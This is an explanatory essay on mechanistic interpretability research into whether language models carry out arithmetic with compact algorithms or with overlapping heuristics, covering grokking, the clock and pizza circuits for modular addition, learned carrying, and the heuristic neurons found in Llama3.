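# Whether Language Models Work by Algorithms or Heuristics, and What That Means for Understanding

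## What separates an algorithm from a bag of heuristics?

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts a very large body of text well. Nobody writes down how the program should add two numbers, follow a board game or recall a capital city, yet current models do all of these. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internals of trained models to find out how. Some report a compact procedure that follows the structure of the problem, which is roughly what people mean by an algorithm. Others report a "bag of heuristics", meaning many overlapping rules of thumb whose contributions add up to the right answer.

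The difference bears on whether models understand anything. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a sceptical position on which a language model approximates "Blockhead", a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981 that mimics intelligence by looking up its replies in a gigantic table. Blockhead's answers could be as good as a person's, so the sceptic's case depends on how a system produces its answers. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and in its highest form a grasp of the principles that unify many separate facts. On that view, a model that adds by one compact rule has a better claim to understand addition than one that uses many unrelated rules, although they expect both kinds of mechanism to coexist in the same model. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic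 Without Algorithms*, asked whether models add by robust algorithms or by memorising training data, and concluded that the models they studied do neither.

### One sum, three ways

Suppose a machine has to add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the sum in hand is 47 + 38.

The machine could store the answer for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. This table would have 10,000 entries, and the one for (47, 38) would be 85. It would make no mistakes within its range, but it would have no entry for 47 + 138. Covering every pair from 0 to 999 would take a million entries. The entries are also independent, so corrupting the one for (47, 38) would leave the one for (38, 47) intact.

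Two heuristics could also find the sum. One responds to the rough size of the two numbers and favours every answer from 80 to 89. The other responds to the final digits, 7 and 8, and favours every answer that ends in 5. Neither is enough alone, since the first leaves ten candidates and the second leaves twenty (5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195). Only 85 satisfies both. If each heuristic adds one point to every answer it favours, then 85 gets two points, 82 and 75 get one each, and 61 gets none. The machine outputs the answer with the most points. The heuristics can add their points in any order without changing the result.

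The school method of addition works column by column. To add 47 and 38, you first add 7 and 8 to get 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. Then you add 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, which makes the answer 85. A hundred single-digit sums and the rule for carrying are enough to add numbers of any length.

The two heuristics give the exact answer whenever the range is right, because each band of ten contains only one number with a given final digit. If the range for 47 + 38 is off by one band, the machine outputs 75 or 95, which is wrong by ten but has the correct final digit. A rough estimate is enough for this sum, since 85 is in the middle of its band. It may not be enough for 42 + 38, where an estimate of 79 falls in the band below and, combined with "ends in 0", gives 70 instead of 80. To place every sum in the right band, the range rule would have to reflect whether the units add up to ten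 or more, which is the same information the school method carries. The two-rule machine is therefore less simple than it looks, unless its builder can say how it finds the range.

The neuroscientist David Marr supplied the standard vocabulary for such comparisons in his book *Vision* (1982), and he too explained it with addition, using a supermarket cash register. His top level is what a device computes and why. For the cash register, this includes the mapping from (47, 38) to 85, general properties such as 38 + 47 giving the same result, and the reason a till should add rather than multiply, which is that buying nothing should cost nothing and the order of the goods should not change the bill. The middle level is the representation and the procedure. One can write forty-seven as 47, as 101111 in binary or as XLVII, and carrying works far better with digits than with Roman numerals. The bottom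 level is the physical device. A child with a pencil and a till with transistors may use the same carrying procedure on entirely different hardware.

The table, the heuristics and the school method compute the same thing for numbers up to 99, and all of them could run on the same chip. They differ at Marr's middle level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models. At the top level, training optimises the prediction of text. Addition is a small part of that task, and a model won't necessarily handle it as a separate problem.

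### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, a type of neural network that *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains for newcomers. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama3-8B, one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000, so it receives "47 + 38 =" as four tokens and never receives the 4 and the 7 as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the human method depends on separating the digits, so models with one token per digit might work differently.

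The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, for example from 47 and 38 to the equals sign, where the answer has to come out. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position by itself. Both parts add their output to a running sum, the residual stream:

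*h*(after the layer) = *h*(before the layer) + *a* + *f*

where *h* is the running sum at one position, *a* the output of attention and *f* the output of the MLP. The MLP in turn consists of thousands of neurons. A neuron's activation is a single number that varies with the input, and each neuron also has a fixed direction, a list of numbers that training has set. The MLP multiplies every activation by its neuron's direction and adds up the results. A neuron that is active when the sum lies in the eighties could in this way push the running sum towards the tokens 80 to 89. A direction that stands for some property of the input or the answer, such as "ends in 5", goes by the name of a feature.

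After the last layer, the model converts the running sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A final formula turns the logits into probabilities. One trip through the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. Because so much of the computation is addition, the architecture suits a bag of heuristics. But later neurons can also build on what earlier ones have computed, so the architecture alone doesn't determine whether a model uses algorithms or heuristics.

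### Finding the parts that do the work

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. If a probe can recover "85" at the equals sign halfway through the layers, the information is present there, but the model may not use it. To find out what a component contributes, researchers have to interfere with it.

Ablation, the bluntest method, involves switching a component off to see what breaks. Setting its activation to zero is easy, but zero may never occur in normal operation, so the model may fail because the value is strange rather than because the component's contribution is missing. Using the component's average activation is usually safer, but Rai and colleagues describe an exception. If the activations lie on a circle, their average is the centre, where no real activation lies. Some models represent numbers by position on a circle,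 for example.

Activation patching replaces a component's value with a real one from another input. Researchers run the model on "47 + 38 =" and on a contrasting prompt such as "21 + 14 =", and store the activations. They then rerun "47 + 38 =" with one component's activation taken from the other run. If 85 becomes less likely and 35 more likely, that component carried information the answer depends on. The reverse experiment puts an activation from 47 + 38 into the run on 21 + 14 and measures how much more likely 85 becomes. As Rai and colleagues explain, removing a component's contribution shows whether it is necessary, while restoring it alone shows whether it is to some degree sufficient. The two tests can easily give different results when heuristics overlap, because removing one range neuron may change little if another covers the same range.

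The components that together carry out a task form a circuit. Its faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that it reproduces by itself, with everything outside it set to average values. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

*F* = (*C* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

where *M* is the performance of the whole model, *C* that of the circuit alone and *E* what remains when every component is set to its average. With *M* = 1, *E* = 0.2 and *C* = 0.8, the faithfulness is 0.75. A high value is good evidence that researchers have found the right parts. It is no evidence about the procedure those parts carry out, since a stored table, a set of heuristics and a carrying circuit could all score 1. Marr gave a similar warning about brains: one should be very cautious in moving from recordings of neurons to claims about algorithms, above all before it is clear what information the task requires.

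### Five marks

Five properties help to tell what kind of procedure a circuit carries out. The most familiar is coverage, meaning correct answers on inputs that were not in the training data. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that the models answered yes whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. This shortcut correctly predicts that "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor", but it also predicts that "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" implies "The banker stopped the actor", which is wrong. The standard training set held 2,158 examples that supported the shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it, so training did little to discourage it. McCoy and colleagues built new examples on which this shortcut and two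 related ones give the wrong answer. Four models that did well on the ordinary test mostly scored below 10% on these examples, where guessing would give 50%. A high average on familiar kinds of input is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the correct rule. Stronger evidence comes from inputs where the suspected heuristic and the correct rule give different answers, which for the two-rule adder means sums near the edge of a band.

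Compactness is harder to define. A complete list of a network's weights and operations specifies a procedure but explains nothing. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, therefore proposes that an informative algorithm must be much smaller than the program that carries it out, with a size of at most *f*(*n*) for a program of size *n*, where *f* grows more slowly than *n*. A counting argument shows that the share of programs with such an algorithm falls to zero as programs get larger. This is a reason not to assume that every large network has one, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that a particular network does, because training does not pick programs at random. Researchers also have no agreed test. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the aim of mechanistic interpretability as finding a succinct algorithmic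 process, and add that the field lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation.

A model that has learned a general procedure should also reuse it across different problems. If it has learned to carry, it should use the same components to do so in 47 + 38, in 147 + 38 and inside a long multiplication. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines a version of this question for sums written in symbols, words and computer code, and *AlgoTrace* (2025) does so for basic operations that might recur across reasoning tasks. Reuse can be partial. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons that matter for one arithmetic operator matter only for that operator, so more than half also matter for at least one other.

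People most readily associate algorithms with ordered steps. In the school method, the tens column needs the carry from the units column, so a mistake in the units can make both digits wrong. The two heuristics don't depend on each other in this way. Without the "ends in 5" rule, the range rule still favours 80 to 89. Patching can test for such dependence by altering an early result and checking whether the later one changes accordingly.

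Errors can also help distinguish one procedure from another. Marr observed that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits. Someone who forgets to carry gets 75 for 47 + 38, and their answers are wrong only on sums that need a carry, and always too low. The range rule can give answers that are too high or too low, and a damaged table entry could hold any number. All three machines could produce a single answer of 75, but a few hundred wrong answers would probably be enough to tell them apart. Ku and colleagues give an example from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. When asked how many letters a list contained, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. How common a number is in text would not affect a procedure that counted the letters.

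### Where the marks come apart

These properties need not occur together. The table of 10,000 sums is always correct within its range but not at all compact. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) raised a harder case. It concluded that a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello probably relies on many independent local rules rather than "a single succinct algorithm". A reader replied in a comment with a textbook circuit that adds binary numbers of any length in a fixed number of steps.

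Such a circuit checks every way a carry could arise at once, instead of passing carries from right to left. In binary, a carry reaches a column if some column further right produces one (both digits are 1) and every column in between passes it on (at least one digit is 1). The circuit's gates, examined one at a time, look like many simple local tests in no particular order, but the circuit is always right, and a short recipe generates it for numbers of any length. The commenter suggests using this as the criterion, so that a list of "heuristics" counts as a parallel algorithm if a short description generates the whole list. This seems right, and it means that a lack of apparent order is weak evidence against an algorithm, particularly in a transformer, which has only a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Marr had already counted serial versus parallel operation as a difference between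 algorithms.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "heuristic". *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) gives the computer science sense, in which people resort to heuristics when they believe that no efficient method solves every case. That sense doesn't fit addition well, because children learn an efficient method for it. Philosophers and psychologists stress speed and fallibility; *Heuristics in philosophy* describes heuristics as "quick and easy to use, but imperfectly reliable". *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) contrasts simple heuristics with looking ahead at future moves, a contrast that has no obvious counterpart in a two-digit sum. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a heuristic is a cue that predicts the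 model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule, so anything that does fully implement the rule is not a heuristic by definition.

The online essay *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* uses the term most broadly. It counts any local, simple and interpretable function learned in training as a heuristic, provided that later layers use its output. A commenter objected that every forward pass splits into functions of that kind. By the essay's definition, the parallel adder and the school method are both bags of heuristics, so the phrase does not distinguish a bag of heuristics from an algorithm.

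For arithmetic, it is more useful to define a heuristic narrowly, as a simple rule that responds to one pattern in the input and favours some answers without settling the answer alone. Such a rule can be incomplete without ever being wrong. For example, if two numbers end in 7 and 8, their sum always ends in 5, but the rule doesn't determine the other digits. The word-overlap shortcut of McCoy and colleagues, by contrast, always gives an answer, but that answer is often wrong. A machine can reach exact answers by combining enough true but incomplete rules, as "between 80 and 89" and "ends in 5" together give 85, whereas a false rule has to be overridden by another rule.

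## Can a neural network learn a clean algorithm?

Small networks trained only on arithmetic can learn a compact procedure, and in a few cases researchers have worked out what it is. Most of this work concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. For example, 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12, because five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Results from 2022 and 2023 on this kind of task set the standard for what interpretability researchers count as a clean mechanism.

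### Memorising first, generalising later

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables such as the one for division modulo 97. Every number was a separate abstract symbol, so a network could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the entries it received. A network trained on half of the division table got almost all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues called this late improvement "grokking". It didn't happen with the table for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, where their networks only memorised the entries they were given, even when those made up 95% of the table.

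Accuracy curves alone can't show what a network has learned by the end of training, so Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of such networks in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their main example was a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,800 sums, for 40,000 passes. It fitted the training sums early and generalised to the remaining pairs after roughly 10,000 passes.

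### Addition by rotation

The network represents each number as a position on a circle. The number *a* has the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, where *p* is the modulus and *k*, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 wind around the circle. With *p* = 12 and *k* = 1, this is an ordinary clock face with 30° per hour. The number 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

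The network holds each position as two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of the angle, so it has to combine coordinates instead of adding angles directly. Two identities from school trigonometry show how:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

At 270° the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. At 150° they are −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

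On the account of Nanda and colleagues, the cosines and sines of *a* and *b* come from the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Attention and the MLP then form the products. Finally, the network gives every candidate answer *c* the score

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

This score equals 1 for the correct answer, which is 2 in the clock example. Its neighbours on the clock face, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The score is easy to compute because it only requires multiplying the coordinates of *a* + *b* by the cosine and sine of *c*'s angle, which the output weights can store.

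Modulo 113, a single frequency can't reliably separate the correct answer from the wrong ones. The positions are so close together that a wrong answer next to the correct one scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, and a small error elsewhere in the network could reverse the order. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the neighbours of the correct answer are the numbers 8 above and 8 below it, since 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full turn. Frequency 35 places the same two numbers almost opposite the correct answer, where they score −0.990, so adding the two scores removes the near-tie. Numbers that are off by 16 still score high at both frequencies, with 0.994 and 0.96, but they score about −0.65 at frequency 52. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

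### Evidence from ablation and training

Regular patterns in the weights could be a by-product of something else, so Nanda and colleagues intervened on them and measured the effect on loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7, while the trained network's loss on unseen sums was 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores increased the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, each relied on three or four frequencies, which varied between networks. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, worse than guessing.

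Nanda and colleagues also tested the procedure more directly. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with the formulas' values, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. Unlike a high faithfulness score, this result supports the description of what the neurons compute, because the substituted values came from that description.

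The same ablations, applied to earlier versions of the network, show that the procedure began forming thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen sums jumped. Up to about pass 1,400, the network did just as well on its training sums without the key frequencies, so it was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it depended increasingly on those frequencies, although its accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. That accuracy rose sharply only once the memorised entries faded, between passes 9,400 and 14,000.

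Nanda and colleagues attribute the change largely to weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Once the network fits its training data, the memorised entries and the circuit both give the right answers on that data, but the circuit uses smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. With less weight decay, their networks took much longer to generalise, and without it or some similar constraint they never did. Weight decay isn't essential for every task, because Power and colleagues produced their division curve without it. But when they compared training methods, adding weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed relative to most of the alternatives.

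*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account, based on two-layer networks that add modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a random mix of frequencies. The frequency that is strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest, and weight decay later prunes the rest. Generalisation may not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) continued training far beyond the usual stopping point and found that accuracy on unseen data could drop substantially.

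### The pizza variant

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the procedure above the "clock" and describes an alternative. The clock must multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, and attention can do this. Zhong and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 59 with constant attention weights, so attention could only add the two positions.

Their "pizza" procedure starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the clock face. For 9 and 5, the midpoint is halfway between the centre and the rim, at 210°. For 1 and 1, it is on the rim at 30°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 modulo 12, including these two, lie on one straight line through the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, and doubling 30° also gives 60°, the position of 2. Each possible answer has its own pair of opposite slices,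 which gives the procedure its name.

The MLP can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and absolute values are easy to build from standard neurons. The score for a candidate *c* becomes

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first creates a weakness that the clock lacks. On the clock face, 10 is opposite 4 and 9 is opposite 3, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Their sums on the clock are 2 and 0, but the procedure can't distinguish them at this frequency.

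Zhong and colleagues found this pattern of errors when they restricted the constant-attention network to one of its circles. Overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it fell to zero for particular differences between the two numbers. With three circles, accuracy recovered to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores on each isolated circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

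Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the rest placed the numbers along lines or twisted curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. A network can therefore add perfectly modulo 59 by a mechanism that nobody has explained.

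### One procedure after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers that share no factors. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so the theorem can be used to find 47 + 38 modulo 91. The sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, so the answer is one of 1, 8, 15 and so on up to 85. It leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 13, so the answer is also one of 7, 20, 33, 46, 59, 72 or 85. The answer is 85, the only number on both lists.

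A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors to use in this way. But at frequency 14, the correct answer scores highest, the numbers 8 above and below it score slightly lower, and those 16 above and below score slightly lower still. An exact list like the two above is called a coset, and McCracken and colleagues call this kind of set an approximate coset. Each frequency produces a different approximate coset around the correct answer, and only the correct answer scores highest in all of them.

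They also derive how many frequencies this takes. If *m* frequencies are chosen at random for modulus *n*, the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

The highest possible score is *m*, so δ is the lead as a share of the maximum. For a lead of one tenth and a probability of one half, four frequencies suffice when *n* = 113 and eight when *n* = 10,000. The number of frequencies in the trained networks grew similarly slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus. Modulo 66, where exact cosets exist, the networks also tended to learn frequencies that produce them. It remains unexplained why networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned every possible frequency, while adding an embedding or another layer reduced the number to a handful.

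In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, the inputs to the neurons of a single frequency formed a filled disc, the shape produced by adding pairs of points on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed nearly the same pattern with either kind of attention. The team concludes that the clock, as an account of this intermediate step, "does not occur naturally in practice". This does not contradict the ablation results of Nanda and colleagues, which are about the frequencies that matter and the form of the final scores. But it means that a description of a network's algorithm can pass demanding tests and still be wrong about one of the steps.

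The remainder account also makes the clean algorithm look more like a bag of heuristics than the clock picture does. A single frequency favours some answers without settling on one, and the frequencies' contributions add up in any order. Individual neurons are even less reliable. He and colleagues show that each neuron adds noise to its signal, and that the noise cancels only across many neurons, as in a majority vote. Some noise remains even then. In their idealised network modulo 23, the correct answer to 9 + 5 scores 10.5, but 18 and 10, which are twice 9 and twice 5, score 4.75, and all other answers score −1. This is still an algorithm, by the criterion that a short description generates all the rules, because one formula covers every neuron and only the frequency and starting angle vary.

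Finding such a formula can depend on the right mathematical tools. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found networks that seemed to use all frequencies, which suggested a messier method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent messiness to how the networks were analyzed. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of a single number, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by their exponents, the network uses only a few frequencies, much as it would for addition. A mechanism that looks complicated may therefore be simple when its inputs are ordered differently.

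### Learning to carry

Modular addition involves no digits, so these results don't show whether a transformer can learn to carry. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) trained small transformers on ordinary addition of 5- to 15-digit numbers, with one token per digit. The models write their answers from left to right, so the hardest digit comes first. In 44444 + 55556 = 100000, the leading 1 depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through every column.

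The algorithm described in the paper sorts the columns into three cases. Two digits that add up to 10 or more always produce a carry, and two that add up to 8 or less never do. If they add up to exactly 9, the column produces a carry only when one arrives from the right. In the example, the units add up to 10 and all the other columns add up to 9, so the carry from the units makes each of them carry too. The model works this out before it writes the first digit of the answer, and reuses the intermediate results for the later digits.

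This is close to the textbook circuit for adding binary numbers. Quirke and colleagues describe the model as settling the open cases in order from right to left. But a two-layer model has too few layers to work through a dozen columns one at a time before it produces its first answer digit, so some of the work presumably happens in parallel.

The errors of an earlier model support their account. A one-layer model from 2024 was right about 99% of the time, but it failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry must pass through several columns. Adding a second layer raised five-digit accuracy above 99.999%. Memorisation can't explain that accuracy, because training covered fewer than 2 million of the 10 billion possible pairs. When Quirke and colleagues ablated individual components, the errors showed which part of the algorithm each one carried out.

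The researchers trained fifteen two-layer addition models across the range of lengths, and all of them contained the parts that the algorithm requires. This is good evidence that the algorithm recurs, but somewhat weaker evidence that nothing else contributes, because the automated search looked for parts that the researchers had specified in advance. Each model handles only the length it trained on, whereas the school method works for any length.

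Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of an addition model into a larger model and trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most of the resulting models became accurate at both, and they used components from the addition model for subtraction as well as addition. Accuracy was lower when the researchers periodically reset the copied components to their original weights, so the reuse required some adjustment.

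### One circuit for numbers and variables

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, tested reuse differently, by training a two-layer transformer on prompts that first assign values to letters and then ask for a sum modulo 59. One prompt might set *b* to 17 and ask for *b* + 19, and another might ask for 17 + 19 directly. A model could learn a separate method for each form, or it could look up the value of *b* and then use the same circuit for both.

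The model converts the letters to numbers before adding them. Attention finds the number assigned to each letter and copies it to the position where the model produces the answer. The MLP then receives almost the same input whether the prompt contained letters or numbers. Exoo and colleagues isolated the part that adds and fed it all 3,481 pairs of numbers. It got 99.94% of them right, with about two errors. The neurons in that part showed the wave patterns known from earlier work on modular addition.

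They had also withheld about 30% of the pairs from training in every form. If 1 + 3 was withheld, the model never trained on 1 + 3, on *c* + 3 with *c* set to 1, or on any other version, yet it got 99.4% of such cases right. It learned to add plain numbers within about 5,000 steps and learned to look up letters mostly after that. Until around step 15,000, it still failed when *b* was the second term, a position in which *b* had never appeared in training. The detailed analysis covers a single trained model, although a second run showed similar stages.

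### Conditions that language models lack

These networks had very little to learn besides arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more and larger circuits to solve harder tasks, and that even their one-layer network took a great deal of manual work to analyse. In a general language model, any circuit for addition has to share its weights with everything else that helps predict text.

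The training data also differed from ordinary text. The network that adds modulo 113 went through the same 3,800 sums thousands of times after it had fitted them, which gave weight decay time to replace the memorised entries. Exoo and colleagues found that their model needed at least a quarter of all possible pairs to generalise to the rest. Quirke and colleagues deliberately added rare sums with long chains of carries. Ordinary text contains sums in whatever proportions people write them. Rules that get the common ones right would already remove most of the arithmetic error, so the pressure to learn an exact procedure is probably weaker.

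How a model receives numbers also matters. The carrying algorithm relies on separate digits, but Llama3-8B receives each number up to 1,000 as a single token. These tokens are more like the symbols in the modular tables, although ordinary sums don't wrap around. A circle of period 10 gives only the final digit, so a model that uses such circles also needs to represent size. Researchers have also found these circular representations, called Fourier features, in large pretrained models, but their presence alone doesn't show that the models add by rotation.

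## What did the study of arithmetic that named the "bag of heuristics" find?

Nikankin and colleagues narrowed whole language models down to the neurons that arithmetic depends on. They studied Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None of the four had received extra training on arithmetic.

Every prompt is an arithmetic problem with two numbers from 0 to 300, such as "226 − 68 =". The answer has to fit in one token, which rules out negative results and anything above 1,000 in the Llama models or 520 in the older Pythia and GPT-J. Division ignores the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 counts as 11. Llama3-8B was right 97% of the time for addition, 96% for subtraction, 84% for multiplication and 92% for division. Llama3-70B scored between 97% and 99% on everything except division, where it scored 73%. Pythia got 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions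 right, and GPT-J got 23% and 9%. Both scored higher on division, but half of the permitted divisions have the answer 0.

### From whole layers to single neurons

The researchers started with activation patching, one attention head or MLP layer at a time. For "226 − 68 =", the replacement values came from an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =". They scored the effect as

*E* = ½ × [ (*P*\*(38) − *P*(38)) / *P*(38) + (*P*(158) − *P*\*(158)) / *P*\*(158) ]

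where *P* is a token's probability before the replacement and *P*\* its probability afterwards. If the replacement raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.01 and lowers that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3, the two fractions are 9 and 2, and the effect is 5.5. The researchers averaged this score over 100 prompts per operator, using only prompts that the model had answered correctly.

The scores suggest that information takes a fairly simple route through Llama3-8B. The first MLP layer works on each number separately and marks some of its properties. For example, one neuron in this layer responds to numbers above 100 and another to numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then copy information to the equals sign, with one main head for each number and one for the operator. The MLPs in the second half of the model turn this information into an answer. A probe could read the answer accurately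 only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

Addition, subtraction and division each need 6 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, while multiplication needs 20. Together with all the MLP layers, these heads form a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operators. Faithfulness is based on performance, defined as the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, so it can be high even when the circuit gives the wrong answer. For example, if the correct answer, 158, had a logit of 19 and 168 had a logit of 20, the circuit would answer 168, but its performance would still be 0.95.

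Nikankin and colleagues next patched the neurons in the later MLP layers one at a time and found that few had much effect. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. The important neurons differ between operators, so the researchers analysed a separate set of 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operator.

### Bands, remainders and digits

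To see what a neuron responds to, the researchers plotted its activation with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. For addition problems, a neuron that responds to results around 250 appears as a diagonal stripe, and one that responds to a first number below 50 appears as a straight band. The researchers also computed which number tokens would get the highest logits if the model immediately converted the fixed direction each neuron writes to into logits.

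Some neurons depend on both numbers, and their directions favour the answers that fit. Nikankin and colleagues call these direct heuristics. Other neurons depend on only one number, and the tokens they favour often make no sense as answers. For instance, one addition neuron responds to numbers below 100, but its top tokens include 922, 169 and 873. The researchers call these indirect heuristics and believe they supply information to later layers.

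They sorted the neurons into five types of heuristic:

- Range heuristics respond when one of the numbers or the result lies in a certain band, such as 150 to 180.
- Remainder heuristics respond to numbers that leave a certain remainder. One multiplication neuron responds to multiples of 13, and the ten answers it favours most are all multiples of 13.
- Digit-pattern heuristics respond to particular digits in particular places, such as a 6 in the tens place.
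- Identical-operand heuristics respond when the two numbers are equal. In subtraction, such a neuron favours the answer 0.
- Several-result heuristics, which the researchers defined only for division, favour a small set of unrelated answers. One favours 1, 2, 7 and 8.

The rule about multiples of 13 is always true, since multiplying a multiple of 13 by any whole number gives another multiple of 13. But it leaves dozens of possible answers below 1,000. The neurons tied to several results look more like stored associations than rules, because nothing about division explains why 1, 2, 7 and 8 belong together.

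A program sorted the neurons by heuristic. For example, subtraction with numbers from 0 to 300 gives 45,451 prompts without a negative result, and 4,440 of these have an answer that ends in 8. To test a neuron for "result ends in 8", the program finds the 4,440 prompts on which the neuron contributes most to the correct answer. If at least 60% of them have an answer that ends in 8, the neuron gets the label. For an indirect heuristic, the program uses the neuron's activation alone. It found at least one label for 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. The researchers couldn't interpret the maps of the remaining neurons.

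The 60% threshold is hard to reach for some labels and easy for others. A neuron with no connection to final digits would match "ends in 8" on about 10% of prompts, so reaching 60% is strong evidence for that label. But the same neuron would match "the result is even" on about half of them, and a mild preference for even results would be enough to reach 60%. The list of possible labels is also long, with 83 different remainder rules for each number and for the result, besides the ranges and digit patterns. The 91% therefore shows that most of the important neurons have some recognisable regularity, but not that the labels describe everything these neurons do.

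### The neurons behind 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues use 226 − 68 = 158 as their running example and show three of the neurons that respond to it. Neuron 4942 in layer 17 responds to the second number alone. It is active when that number lies between 5 and 25, between 55 and 75, and so on in steps of 50, so 68 activates it. This is an indirect heuristic, and it doesn't favour 158. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and it favours the tokens in that band. Neuron 1582 in layer 30 responds to results that end in 8 and favours tokens that end in 8.

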